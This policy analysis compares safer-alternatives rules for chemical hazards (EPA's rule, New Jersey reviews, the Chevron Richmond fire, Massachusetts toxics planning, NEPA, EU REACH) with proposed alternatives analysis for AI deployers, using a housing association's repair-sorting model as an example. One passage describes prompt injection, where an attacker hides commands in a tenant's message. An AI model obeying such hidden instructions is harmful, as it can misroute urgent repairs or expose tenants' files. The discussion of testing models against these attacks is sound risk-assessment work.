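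EPA's case against the 2024 adoption duty uses the plain test, under which benefits must at least cover costs. Accidents at the plants subject to the duty cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023. Safer measures would have to prevent at least 60% of that to cover the cost of adopting them, and 75% if the cost of evaluations and practicability assessments at the same plants is included. EPA knows of no data to suggest that they would achieve so much. If costs were allowed to reach three times the benefits, the required reduction would be only about 25%. EPA has no good data for that figure either, but it is much more plausible.

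Past accident costs may also understate what is at stake. EPA acknowledges that they leave out some kinds of damage it has not priced. They also leave out disasters that nearly happened. In 2018 an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, did more than $550 million of damage, according to the Environmental Protection Network. A tank of hydrofluoric acid stood 150 feet from the blast. Flying debris missed the tank, so the recorded costs cover the explosion but not the toxic cloud that could have spread over the city.

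EPA also notes that six of the 43 refinery sites with hydrofluoric acid units accounted for 89% of the accident costs at those sites over the ten years. It takes this as evidence that most sites manage the risk effectively. That may be true, but ten years of data provide little evidence about accidents that happen less than once a decade. A cost-benefit test based on past costs would exempt nearly all of the other 37 sites, even though they hold the same acid and a similar failure could endanger the people nearby.

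### When the alternative is a smaller AI model

The housing association from the earlier example might consider replacing a large general-purpose model with a small one for sorting tenants' repair messages. A small model will usually contain less information that could help an attacker. If someone gained control of it, it would probably also be worse at finding weaknesses in the association's computer systems. The small model is therefore likely to be inherently safer against misuse by attackers.

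The ranking may reverse for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the association receives 20,000 messages a year, and one in 100 is urgent, such as a suspected gas leak. If the large model misfiles 1% of messages and the small one 4%, and these rates are the same for urgent messages, the large model misfiles two urgent messages a year and the small one eight. A web form with no AI avoids both models' errors but is harder to use for tenants who have trouble with forms or do not write the language well.

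Manipulation is harder to predict. An attacker can hide instructions for the model in a tenant's message, a technique called prompt injection. A small model may be worse at telling a tenant's complaint from a command, but a large model may be better at following complicated commands, including the attacker's, and able to do more damage once it starts. Size alone does not determine which effect is stronger, and a result for one pair of models may not hold for another. The association, or more realistically its supplier, would have to run the same attacks against both models on this task, and run them again when the supplier changes either one.

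The comparison then needs to account for both how often attacks succeed and what a successful attack could do. Suppose 40 of 500 attacks succeed against the small model and 15 of 500 against the large one. If the small model can only attach a department's name to a message, while the large one can open tenants' files, the 15 successful attacks on the large model matter far more than the 40 on the small one.

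Feasibility also works differently for AI. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run, so disputes will mostly be about lost quality. Some lost quality only inconveniences people and some harms them, and a carelessly written rule could count both as costs of switching to the smaller model.

Suppose the small model would save the association $20,000 a year in fees and avoid $30,000 of expected harm from attacks. Its extra mistakes would cost $15,000 in staff time and do $45,000 of harm to tenants by misrouting urgent repairs. If the association treats all the mistakes as a cost of switching, the net cost is $40,000 against a benefit of $30,000. The switch then fails a plain cost-benefit test, but a "reasonably practicable" rule that allows costs up to three times the benefit would require it.

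Counting harm to people separately gives the opposite answer. The small model avoids $30,000 of harm but causes $45,000, so people are $15,000 worse off. It is therefore not the safer option, and the question of feasibility should not arise. A test that deliberately favours safety over money, as the British one does, can push a firm towards the more dangerous option if the alternative's own harms are counted as financial costs. A requirement for AI should therefore have the deployer add up all the harms first and apply the feasibility clause only to an option that is safer.

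The dollar figures would be far less reliable than in the chemical case. EPA had ten years of reported accidents from thousands of sites and still could not tell whether safer measures would pay for themselves. A housing association would mostly be guessing. To assess the risk from a system's access, it could borrow the idea of the worst possible release and count the tenants' files the system could disclose, or the payments it could make, if an attacker controlled it completely. The count would be the same whatever the cause, and would not require estimating how likely the attack is. There is no obvious equivalent for a model's abilities, so comparing models by ability has to rest on test results and on someone's judgement about which tests matter for the task.

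## What analysis-only rules changed at chemical plants

EPA has trouble showing whether safer measures pay for themselves partly because it has few results to measure. No plant has yet had to comply with a federal version of the requirement, so the evidence comes from New Jersey, Contra Costa County and investigations of individual accidents. California's refinery rules are less useful here because they also require refineries to adopt safer measures.

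### New Jersey's 91 reports

Plants in New Jersey have filed reviews of inherently safer technology since 2008, and chemical plants did similar reviews before that under a 2005 state security standard. The state's Department of Environmental Protection examined 91 reports filed between 2016 and mid-2021 and found that 37 plants (41%) had adopted or scheduled a total of 118 new measures. None of the plants had completely stopped using a listed substance as a direct result of its reviews.

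A few plants account for many of the measures. One plant in a miscellaneous group that includes warehouses and packaging sites reported 17, more than all sixteen food plants combined. Chemical plants filed less than a third of the reports but accounted for 65 of the 118 measures.

The department gives examples for each industry, 29 in all if each industry's list counts separately. It treats all of them as inherently safer technology. Under the order of preference, most of them belong further down:

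| Tier | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Pumps without seals that can leak; removing unneeded pipes and equipment; replacing propane forklifts | 4 |
| Passive | Corrosion-resistant metal; more reliable heat exchangers; secondary containment for spills | 4 |
| Active | Leak detectors, alarms, automatic shutdowns, computer controls, ventilation, water and foam systems | 17 |
| Procedural | Uniform pipe labels; a dedicated staging area; better emergency communication | 3 |
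| Unclear | Three new reactors with updated design and better instruments | 1 |

Ten of the 17 active measures are alarms, detectors, interlocks (devices that stop equipment when a reading goes out of range) or systems that a detector sets off. These are add-on safeguards, so a water plant that installs a leak detector in its chlorine room still holds as much chlorine as before.

Some of the sorting is debatable. An engineer could classify a pump without seals as passive, and the forklifts reduce only the risk of fire. But none of the four measures in the top tier replaces a listed substance, and only removing unneeded pipes might slightly reduce the amount a plant holds.

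The department does not sort all 118 measures by tier or report how much of each substance the plants held before and after, so a plant that had halved its ammonia stock would count the same as one that had added an alarm. The examples are also not a random sample. For chemical plants, the department says it picked some of the more significant measures. If it did the same elsewhere, the full list probably contains a smaller share of inherent measures than the table does.

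It is also unclear how many of the 118 measures the reviews caused. The department credits the reviews, but it relies on what plants reported. The same plants must also do ordinary hazard analyses, which routinely recommend alarms and interlocks, and they periodically replace old control systems anyway. Some of the measures were only scheduled. For those years, 118 is probably closer to an upper limit on the reviews' effect than to an estimate of it.

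The finding that no plant eliminated a substance may have the opposite bias. The department counted reports from plants on its register. A plant that gave up its only listed substance would presumably have left the register and stopped filing, so the count could miss the most successful cases. A regulator could check for this by recording every plant that leaves the programme and asking why.

### Accident rates

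In 2022 EPA reconsidered its 2019 finding that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules. It decided, based partly on comments from the New Jersey department, that New Jersey's plants in the relevant industries had too few accidents, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion about the rule.

Suppose a state expects ten accidents over ten years, and a new rule lowers the expected number to seven. If accidents happen independently of each other, the state would still have about a 22% chance of recording seven or fewer without the rule. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only if the count fell to four or fewer, which would happen without the rule about 3% of the time. A rule would need to prevent around 60% of accidents to have a better than even chance of producing a count that low.

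The 2019 comparison therefore could not have detected or ruled out a modest benefit in New Jersey, so EPA was wrong to treat it as evidence that the rules do not work.

An accident rate is also a poor measure of inherent safety. A plant that cuts its chlorine stock by 90% may have as many small leaks as before, so its accident rate would stay the same even though its worst possible leak would be far smaller. Places tend to adopt strict rules because they have many dangerous plants or have just had a bad accident, as California did after the Richmond fire. Comparing such a place with the national average can make its rules appear to have failed.

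After discounting the rate comparison, EPA based the 2024 rule on the views of accident investigators and other researchers, on case studies and on its own technical judgement. In its 2026 proposal, EPA says it should not impose large costs on whole industries without data showing that a requirement works, although it accepts that such data are scarce. The 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal therefore differ mostly on who has the burden of proof when the data are inconclusive.

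EPA also points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while federal law did not require any plant to do the analysis. This is reasonable evidence that plants can become safer without it, but it does not rule out that the analysis would help further, particularly with the rare, severe accidents that make up a small part of the count.

Accidents fell by 30%, from 50 to 35, at the 662 plants that the 2024 rule singled out for heavier duties, compared with 45% at all plants. The 662 plants make up about 6% of registered sites but had 27% of the accidents that caused harm off-site. EPA uses the 27% figure to argue that most such accidents happen elsewhere. The plants' share is disproportionate partly because a recent accident was one of the criteria for putting a plant in the group.

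According to the environmental coalition that Earthjustice represents, chemical accidents forced more than 764,000 people to evacuate or shelter in place between 2004 and 2025. That is a good reason to want better prevention, but it does not show that a written analysis would provide it.

### The 60% break-even

EPA calculated that the adoption duty would break even if it prevented 60% of accident costs. It divided the duty's yearly cost, $168.7 million, by average accident costs of $277.6 million a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on which accident costs EPA counted.

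Off-site property damage from these plants came to $12.92 million over the ten years, less than half of one per cent of the total. Most of the rest is presumably damage to the plants themselves, which companies have a strong reason to avoid even without a rule. The record includes almost no accidents that devastated a neighbourhood, the kind that inherently safer design is best at limiting.

The total also depends heavily on a few sites. EPA estimates accident costs at refineries with hydrofluoric acid alkylation at $31.8 million per site over the decade. For 43 sites, that is about $1.37 billion, half the total for all 662 plants. The 2018 explosion in Superior, Wisconsin, accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. Because so few events determine the average, a different ten years could have given a very different break-even point.

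A rare disaster missing from the record could change the break-even substantially. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 1% chance each year that one of the 662 plants has an accident costing $10 billion. That adds $100 million a year in expected costs and lowers the break-even from about 60% to 45%. A ten-year record would have about a 90% chance of including no such accident. If the annual chance were 0.1%, the break-even would hardly change. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the 60% figure is much less certain than it looks.

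An explosion and fire struck the hydrofluoric acid unit of a Philadelphia refinery in 2019. According to a news report that Earthjustice cites, the company's worst-case plan described a release of 143,262 pounds of the acid in ten minutes, forming a cloud that could travel more than seven miles and affect over a million people.

Rules that require only analysis would need to prevent a much smaller share of accident costs to break even than rules that also require adoption. EPA estimates that all three duties together would cost the 662 plants $208.9 million a year. Without adoption, evaluation and practicability assessment would cost about $40 million and would break even if they led plants to prevent 14% of accident costs. Evaluation alone would cost about $13 million and would need to prevent about 5%. EPA has no good evidence about whether it would prevent that much. These figures leave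 out the cost of any measures that plants then chose to adopt, though plants that are free to refuse will mostly choose measures they expect to be worthwhile.

### The Chevron refinery in Richmond

On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured in the crude oil unit of Chevron's Richmond refinery, leading to a fire. Sulphur compounds in the hot oil had corroded the steel until it was too thin to hold. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body, published its final report on the accident, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire*, in 2015. The CSB investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but does not write or enforce rules.

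The CSB found that Chevron repeatedly failed over ten years to apply inherently safer design and upgrade the unit's corroded piping, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014). The company had decided not to upgrade the section that later ruptured. The CSB believed better material could have prevented the accident, according to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*.

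The neighbours had good reason to want the better pipe, however it is classified. The CSB calls it inherently safer, but an engineer who followed Kletz's definitions strictly might call it a passive safeguard, since it carries as much hot oil as the old one.

Chevron's hazard analysis of the unit did not identify this kind of corrosion as a possible cause of a leak, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) on California's process safety rules. Chevron had no formal method for finding such corrosion, so a team noticed it only if a member happened to know about it. The summary describes this as a weakness at Chevron's US refineries generally, not only at Richmond. Chevron later added systematic reviews of corrosion and similar damage to its hazard analyses.

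Neither state nor federal workplace rules required refineries to use inherently safer processes at the time. Richmond, in Contra Costa County, had its own safety ordinance. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2018), the ordinance required the refinery to submit a safety plan, opened the plan to public review and allowed the city to demand changes, but the pipe stayed in place. The city strengthened the ordinance's provisions on inherently safer systems in 2014, and the CSB accepted this as an adequate response.

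The fire is an imperfect test of analysis-only rules because the main regulators had not asked for the analysis. The CSB thought a more detailed analysis of safeguards could have identified the need for better pipe. That is plausible, but investigators who already know which pipe failed can see that need much more easily than a team looking at a whole refinery.

After the fire, Chevron had to rebuild the damaged unit, so it could no longer argue that replacing the pipes would waste working equipment. It chose 9-Chrome, an alloy that resists corrosion better than the carbon steel it replaced but not as well as stainless steel. The ISHN article reports that Chevron had put stainless steel in the same part of a nearly identical unit at its El Segundo refinery in 2001 because it considered that the safest material. Chevron may have had good reasons to choose differently at Richmond, but the CSB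 found no documented review of inherently safer options, so outsiders could not judge those reasons.

Serious accidents have continued in the county. Jenkins reports in *CSB issues final investigation report on 2023 Marathon plant fire* that a heater tube ruptured at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez in November 2023. The fire severely burned one employee and did about $350 million of damage to the plant. One accident is weak evidence of whether the county's rules work, for the same reason that New Jersey's low counts are.

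### Why the effect was small

Existing equipment is the most obvious obstacle. Most of the New Jersey plants had been in the state's programme for many years, and switching to a safer substance can mean scrapping equipment that still works. Food plants rejected carbon dioxide refrigeration partly for this reason. A review every five years will often come when nothing needs replacing.

In its *Status Change Summary* of recommendations to California's governor and legislature, the CSB also calls for the analysis to start automatically at better moments, including the construction of new processes, rebuilds, major repairs and the period after an accident. Timing matters less for AI deployers, because models are much easier to replace than refinery equipment.

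But the Richmond rebuild shows that old equipment is only part of the explanation. Firms also decide for themselves what is feasible. The New Jersey department reports that many chemical plants have no feasible alternative to their listed substance and have already reduced their stocks as far as possible. This may well be true of most such plants, since a plant that makes a product from chlorine cannot easily do without chlorine. The department also reports that a few plants identified further measures but rejected them, mainly for economic reasons. The state cannot overrule those decisions.

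The Richmond case weakens EPA's argument that owners are best placed to decide. Chevron had already used a better material in a nearly identical unit but left the old pipe in place, so its expertise was not enough.

An outside expert might have asked why Richmond did not have El Segundo's steel. The CSB wanted technically competent regulators to review refineries' hazard analyses thoroughly, but it found that California's workplace safety agency lacked the resources to oversee refineries. A requirement for AI would face the same shortage of resources. Having someone from outside the deployer add options to the list would help, because the deployer's staff may know only the products that suppliers have shown them.

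Loose categories also make it easy to report progress. New Jersey's headings match Kletz's four strategies, but plants reported leak detectors and the state counted them. A manager who needs something to report can buy a detector for far less than the cost of changing the process. Similarly, a housing association could keep its AI agent's full powers, add an output filter and report the filter as a safer alternative. A rule could prevent this by requiring firms to report each tier separately and give a figure for the remaining hazard, such as the pounds of chlorine on site or the number of tenants' files the system can open.

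Firms that decline a safer option also face little public pressure. The New Jersey department's four-page account of the 91 reports does not name any plants, so residents cannot learn from it that a nearby plant found a safer measure and rejected it because of the cost. Publicity has limits, however. Richmond's residents could review the refinery's safety plan, but if the analysis behind it had missed the corrosion, the plan would have given them nothing to object to.

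In the New Jersey rule's defense, the department looked at a late round of reviews. Nearly all long-registered plants were on at least their second or third review, and both refineries said they had already adopted many measures from earlier studies. About 40% of plants still found something new to do. Chemical plants had been doing reviews the longest and were the most likely to report new measures, at 59%, so plants do not seem to run out of improvements quickly. But that rate may be high because complicated plants have more to improve.

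The earlier measures were mostly of the same kind. Water plants that use chlorine, for example, had moved it indoors and added detectors, automatic shutdowns, scrubbers to clean escaping gas, and water sprays. These reduce the danger to neighbours but leave the chlorine on site.

The smaller measures may still be worth more than their place in the order of preference suggests. Several New Jersey plants reported upgrading the metal in their pipes or heat exchangers. A similar upgrade at Richmond could have prevented a fire that led thousands of people to seek medical treatment.

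## Whether compulsory planning changes decisions: toxics and environmental review

New Jersey's 91 reports are too few to show how much compulsory analysis changes what firms do. Two other kinds of US law offer more evidence. In the 1990s, 14 states made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has made federal agencies compare their projects with alternatives. Both kinds of law generally let whoever had to do the analysis make the final choice.

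### The Massachusetts programme

Massachusetts's 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act covers manufacturers and some other businesses with at least ten full-time employees. A site generally falls under the act if it manufactures or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed substance in a year, or otherwise uses 10,000 pounds. Illingworth (2025), in *Implementing Toxics Use Reduction*, puts the number of sites at a little over 400.

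Each site must report every year how much of each listed chemical it used, wasted, shipped in products and released. It pays a yearly fee based on how many listed chemicals it uses and how many people it employs. Every two years it must also write a plan that identifies ways to use or waste less and works out which would save money. The act doesn't ban any of the chemicals or require the site to carry out its plan.

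A state-certified planner must approve the site's plan, and MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator, audits several plans a year, according to its *Reporting Year 2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026). The site doesn't send the plan to the state for approval.

Firms also get a lot of free help. One state office sends engineers on confidential visits to companies, and had 20 to 30 employees during the 1990s, according to Reibstein, a senior analyst there. A university institute tests substitutes in its laboratory, trains staff and gives grants. *Enhancing Competitiveness through Toxics Use Reduction* (Hannahan, Tenney and Hudson 2026), a report by that institute, cites an industry estimate totaling $20,500 and 108 hours of staff time to develop an alternative to trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic cleaning solvent. Massachusetts firms can get free help with this work because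 the yearly fees pay for it.

MassDEP measures progress since 2007 by counting only the industries and chemicals whose reporting rules have stayed the same:

| Millions of pounds | 2007 | 2024 | Change | Change after adjusting for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 792 | 375 | −53% | −71% |
| Created as waste | 75 | 51 | −33% | −59% |
| Released on site | 6.2 | 1.6 | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal | 25 | 27 | +6% | −35% |

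These reductions are large, but the plans did not cause all of them. One company, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of reported use in 2007 and stopped operating in Massachusetts in 2014. Use by all the other sites fell by at most 37%. The adjustment for output also depends on self-reported figures from the firms.

Releases fell much faster than waste. In 2007, sites released about 8% of the waste they created, and in 2024 they released about 3%. If the share had stayed at 8%, the reduction in waste would have cut releases by only a third. The rest of the drop probably came mostly from capturing or treating more of the waste, which is an add-on safeguard.

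The number of reporting sites also fell, from 728 in the early 1990s to 425 in 2024, partly because of rule changes such as a higher threshold for certain chemicals in 2007. Of the 26 sites that left the programme between 2023 and 2024, 13 had cut their use to below the thresholds, nine had closed, one had cut its staff and three had failed to report. The 13 could be successes, but a site can also fall below a threshold by producing less. MassDEP accepts that raw totals cannot measure progress, so it uses the fixed group.

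### Comparing states

A better test is to compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states with planning laws. She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of plants' reported releases, to compare changes in total pounds released, pollution prevention activities and the number of chemicals reported.

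Suppose releases fall by 40% at plants that have to plan and by 25% at plants that do not. The 25% drop is probably due to something that affects all plants, such as better technology, so the planning law accounts for only the other 15 percentage points.

Bennear found that plants with planning duties had larger decreases in total pounds released and were more likely to practise source reduction, changing a process so that it creates less waste. Researchers who have summarised the full paper put the extra decrease at about 30% and report that it faded after roughly six years. If so, plants may have found savings that nobody had looked for when they made their first plans, and fewer in later rounds. Massachusetts seems to allow for this, since a site there may plan for savings in energy or water instead after several rounds.

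O'Rourke and Lee (2004), in *Mandatory planning for environmental innovation*, studied only the Massachusetts act, looking at what it had achieved, how the state had implemented it and how it motivated firms. They found it distinct from existing regulatory programmes. A study of one state can help explain how a plan leads to changes in a factory, but it cannot show how many of those changes would have happened without the act.

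Source reduction seems to work when plants carry it out. EPA analysed 470,000 projects and found that reported releases fell sharply in the year of the project and kept falling the next year. It estimates that the projects prevented between 6 billion and 19 billion pounds of releases from 1991 to 2021, depending on the method. But these findings don't show that requiring firms to write a plan causes them to carry out more projects.

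### Separating the plan from fees, publicity and advice

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) tested six other state measures to reduce pollution: free technical advice, education, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for not reporting. The sample was 6,486 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and it included only chemicals whose reporting rules had not changed. A plant that closed or dropped below a threshold therefore could not be counted as a success.

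State programmes cut the average plant's releases by an estimated 11% to 15%. A simple before-and-after comparison of the same plants would have shown a 31% cut. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore had other causes, which is a reason to be cautious about the Massachusetts totals.

None of the six measures was a duty to plan. Massachusetts combined several of them with its planning duty, so a comparison of states with and without planning laws could attribute the effects of advice and fees to planning. But Bui and Kapon found that plants released less when other states offered advice or education to their industry. If knowledge spreads this way, plants in states without planning laws also benefited from the laws elsewhere, and Bennear's comparison would understate the effect of planning laws.

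The fee itself gives a firm a reason to drop a chemical, since each one adds to the bill. Bui and Kapon found that fees and penalties affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Plants may have released less of those chemicals, or they may only have reported them more carefully. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

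Publicity may matter more than either. O'Toole, Yu and colleagues, in *Policy instruments for reducing toxic releases*, compared states and found that information programmes based on the federal register seemed to matter more than enforcement or direct regulation. Every plant in Bennear's study reported to that register, so federal disclosure cannot explain the difference she found, but state disclosure might explain some of it. Massachusetts publishes how much of each chemical a site uses as well as how much it releases, and neighbours and customers can read those figures without seeing the plan.

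*Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* is the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of the planning duty. It covers plants owned by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2001. Plants adopted more pollution prevention in states with mandatory planning and in states with reporting requirements. Planning worked better at plants already experienced in pollution prevention. Numerical goals reduced pollution only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

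The planning duty therefore probably has some effect of its own, but it helps most where managers are already willing. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* describes a Massachusetts manufacturer, Acushnet, that replaced trichloroethylene with a cheaper water-based cleaner. The company had already committed to environmental planning when the act passed, though its director of environmental affairs said the law "took us to the next level". A statistical comparison can attribute to the law choices that a willing firm would have made anyway. Results also differ by state. Bui and Kapon found that plants in states with early programmes released 22% less on average than plants in states that acted later.

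Campbell and Levenstein, in *Low Hanging Fruit*, interviewed the certified planners in Massachusetts and concluded that planning had brought about only limited change. A plan that judges changes by whether they save money can find savings that managers overlooked, but it gives them no reason to pay for safety. New Method Plating, a family firm in Worcester, recently eliminated trichloroethylene and saves $57,000 a year. But it had a state grant and technical support, and federal restrictions on the solvent were approaching, so a plan alone might not have been enough.

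### Environmental review of federal projects

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, liken compulsory planning rules to the planning requirements of the National Environmental Policy Act. The act covers federal agencies, including when they permit private projects. If a major action would significantly affect the environment, the agency must publish an environmental impact statement that compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. A shorter assessment can determine whether a full statement is needed, and most routine actions need neither.

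In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency's comparison of alternatives does not bind its decision. The Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort in Washington State after studying several sizes of resort and the option of having none. Opponents argued that it also needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Court rejected that argument and said the agency could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing the whole local herd of mule deer, as long as it had followed the procedure. The Court said the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed" action but not "unwise" action. Local opponents kept fighting the resort, and it was never built.

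An agency can also narrow the comparison by how it describes its purpose. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration had reviewed a plan to expand an airport in Toledo, Ohio, to serve as a cargo hub. It examined in detail only the options of approving the expansion or doing nothing. A federal appeals court accepted this because the agency had reasonably defined its goal as helping to launch a new cargo hub in Toledo, and an expansion elsewhere would not have met that goal.

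Courts have since become more deferential. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The environmental review ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it did not adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail, and said that a flaw in a review does not by itself justify cancelling the approval.

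The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, has also withdrawn the common rules it had issued for all agencies since 1978. The withdrawal followed an order from President Trump in January 2025 and took effect that April, and agencies now rely on their own procedures. They must still consider alternatives because the National Environmental Policy Act itself requires it. A 2023 amendment limits this duty to a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. EPA's safer-alternatives rules have likewise been adopted and repealed while the Clean Air Act stayed in place. These cases suggest that a similar duty for AI would last longer in a statute than in regulations.

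### Whether reviews altered projects

The National Environmental Policy Act is more than 50 years old, but there is little evidence about its outcomes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that agencies had little data on the number or cost of their reviews and described the benefits mostly in qualitative terms.

John Ruple and Mark Capone tried to measure the effect in a 2016 study of oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. They compared projected impacts at different stages of review and found that the process led to versions with substantially smaller impacts. This is the best kind of evidence available on the question, but a company that expects to bargain may start by asking for more than it needs, which would exaggerate the reduction. The agency that manages most of this land can also impose conditions under separate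 legal powers, so a similar review by an agency without such powers might have achieved less.

Some of the effect may come from agencies avoiding the full review. If an agency adds measures that make a project's expected damage no longer significant, it needs only the shorter assessment. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that this may be one of the act's main environmental benefits. Agencies do this because the full statement is slow and expensive. The Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average.

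The council had already studied the act's effectiveness in 1997. It credited the act with making agencies consider environmental consequences and listen to the public, but found that agencies sometimes began the review after they had effectively made their decision, and that many aimed mainly to produce a document that would survive a lawsuit. Still, lawsuits are part of why agencies take the reviews seriously, because an opponent can use a careless comparison to delay a project even though the law does not require the agency to choose differently. The deference in *Seven County* weakens that pressure and may make reviews both shorter and less influential.

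### Management-based regulation of AI

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks and plan how to manage them, while the regulator doesn't specify a technology or a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is an influential account of this approach, with food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention as its cases.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI needs the same treatment because AI systems serve too many purposes and change too quickly for fixed rules, and regulators know less about them than the firms do. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating on the basis of postcodes that correlate with race. Under the proposal, firms would document what a system does, what it is for and how it could fail or cause harm. They would then set up procedures to manage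 those risks, keep monitoring the system and let regulators or outside auditors see the records. The proposal would still allow fixed rules for well-understood problems.

Their case rests partly on Bennear's results and on a study of safety planning by juice producers, which found fewer foodborne illnesses. This evidence supports them to a degree, but their proposal would require a firm to carry out its procedures, while a Massachusetts site can ignore its plan. Evidence that plans had some effect even when firms could ignore them is therefore encouraging for their proposal, but it is less informative about how much a firm would do if the law required only a written comparison of AI systems.

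Coglianese and Crum also come close to requiring a safer-alternatives analysis. They say that any assessment should compare the system's mistakes with those of the people who do the work now, and that a regulator could require testing before deployment to make that comparison. This would cover the option of using no AI, but not a weaker model or the same model with less access, which a firm could leave out of its plan.

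An obvious objection to compulsory planning is that it turns into paperwork. Coglianese and Crum accept that, without oversight, firms may "go through the motions", and they call for audits. The environmental reviews suggest that even an analysis open to court challenge may come too late to affect the decision. The risk of empty paperwork is greater for AI because a deployer can have a model draft a plausible comparison in minutes, so a long document no longer shows even that the firm made an effort, as it did in 1990. An auditor would learn more from test results for the rejected option, or from a record that someone tried it.

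The results of toxics plans were also easier to check than those of most AI plans will be, because anyone could see whether a plant used fewer pounds of a toxic chemical the next year. Counting the files that an AI system can open would show only whether its access had been reduced. If a deployer reports only that it considered a smaller model, nobody can tell whether the analysis changed anything.

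The Massachusetts toxics program probably got much of its effect from giving firms a place to get technical advice. A housing association that wants to sort repair messages is unlikely to know which small models can do it, and would have to pay someone to find out. A public laboratory could test several models on common tasks and publish the results, so that thousands of deployers would not have to repeat the work. Fees on deployers could pay for the laboratory, as fees on firms do in Massachusetts. The published results would also make it harder for deployers to claim that no smaller system was good enough.

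Smaller models are usually cheaper, so an organization that looks for savings when it plans should find them. The main drawback of restricting access is inconvenience. If the association's agent cannot open tenants' files, a clerk has to look things up. A planning duty that works mainly by revealing savings would probably do more to reduce model size than to reduce access.

The Toledo case shows how a deployer could avoid the comparison by how it words its purpose. If the association writes that its purpose is "to deploy an AI agent for tenant services", a web form can't meet that purpose and is excluded. If it writes that its purpose is to get urgent repairs to a contractor within an hour, the form remains an option. An alternatives requirement for AI should therefore make the deployer describe the task without naming a technology.

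The rule should also specify when the analysis happens. Two-year plans suited factories whose equipment lasted for decades, and the effect Bennear found apparently faded as the easy savings ran out. AI deployers get new options every few months, so they might keep finding improvements if they repeat the analysis. The rule should require an analysis before the contract and another before the deployer adds any new kind of access, since a review that begins afterwards is likely to justify what the deployer has already done.

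The thresholds that trigger an analysis may change more decisions than the analysis itself. Some Massachusetts sites cut their chemical use until they no longer had to report, and federal agencies reduce a project's damage to avoid a full environmental impact statement. If an AI rule required the full analysis only for systems that can make payments or open more than 1,000 people's files, some deployers would remove those permissions to avoid it, which would also remove the hazard. Others would split one agent into two that each stayed under the limit, so the rule would have to count connected systems together.

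## Making substitution a condition of use: the EU's REACH authorisation

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's main chemicals regulation and dates from 2006. Under its authorisation rules, a firm that wants to go on using certain substances needs permission, and it has to file an analysis of alternatives to get it. A factory in Massachusetts, by contrast, can write a plan to use less of a toxic chemical and then ignore it.

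Authorisation reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator normally has to show that something is dangerous enough to ban, and people may keep using it while the evidence is unclear. Under authorisation the ban comes first, and the firm has to prove that it deserves an exception. If nobody can tell whether a safer substitute would work, the regulator is supposed to refuse the exception.

### From listing to review

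The system covers substances "of very high concern", mainly those that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, or that persist and build up in living things. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a list of candidates and, after consulting the public, recommends some of them for Annex XIV, the list of substances that need authorisation. One recent consultation ran from 2 February to 2 May 2026, according to the compliance firm APA Engineering. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which substances to add to Annex XIV.

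Each entry in Annex XIV has a sunset date, after which nobody may use the substance in the EU without an authorisation, and a latest application date at least 18 months earlier. For chromium trioxide, which platers use to put a hard or shiny layer on metal, the latest application date was 21 March 2016 and the sunset date was 21 September 2017. A firm that applies by the earlier date may keep using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides.

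A manufacturer, importer or user can apply for authorisation, alone or as a group, and describes the uses itself. The application includes a report on how much of the substance people are exposed to and an analysis of alternatives. The analysis covers the alternatives' risks, whether they are technically and economically feasible, and any research the applicant has done on them. If it finds a suitable alternative, the applicant has to add a substitution plan with a timetable.

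Two committees of experts nominated by the member states then have ten months to draft opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment looks at hazards and exposure, and the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis looks at costs, benefits and the feasibility of alternatives.

Meanwhile, ECHA publishes a description of the use and invites anyone to send information about alternatives. A company that sells a substitute can therefore tell the committees that it works and what it costs. The American rules on chemical plants give rival suppliers no such role. But rivals do not always respond. For one authorisation that came up for renewal in 2021, ECHA records that an eight-week consultation drew no comments. The committees had to question the company seeking renewal three times before they agreed their opinions that September.

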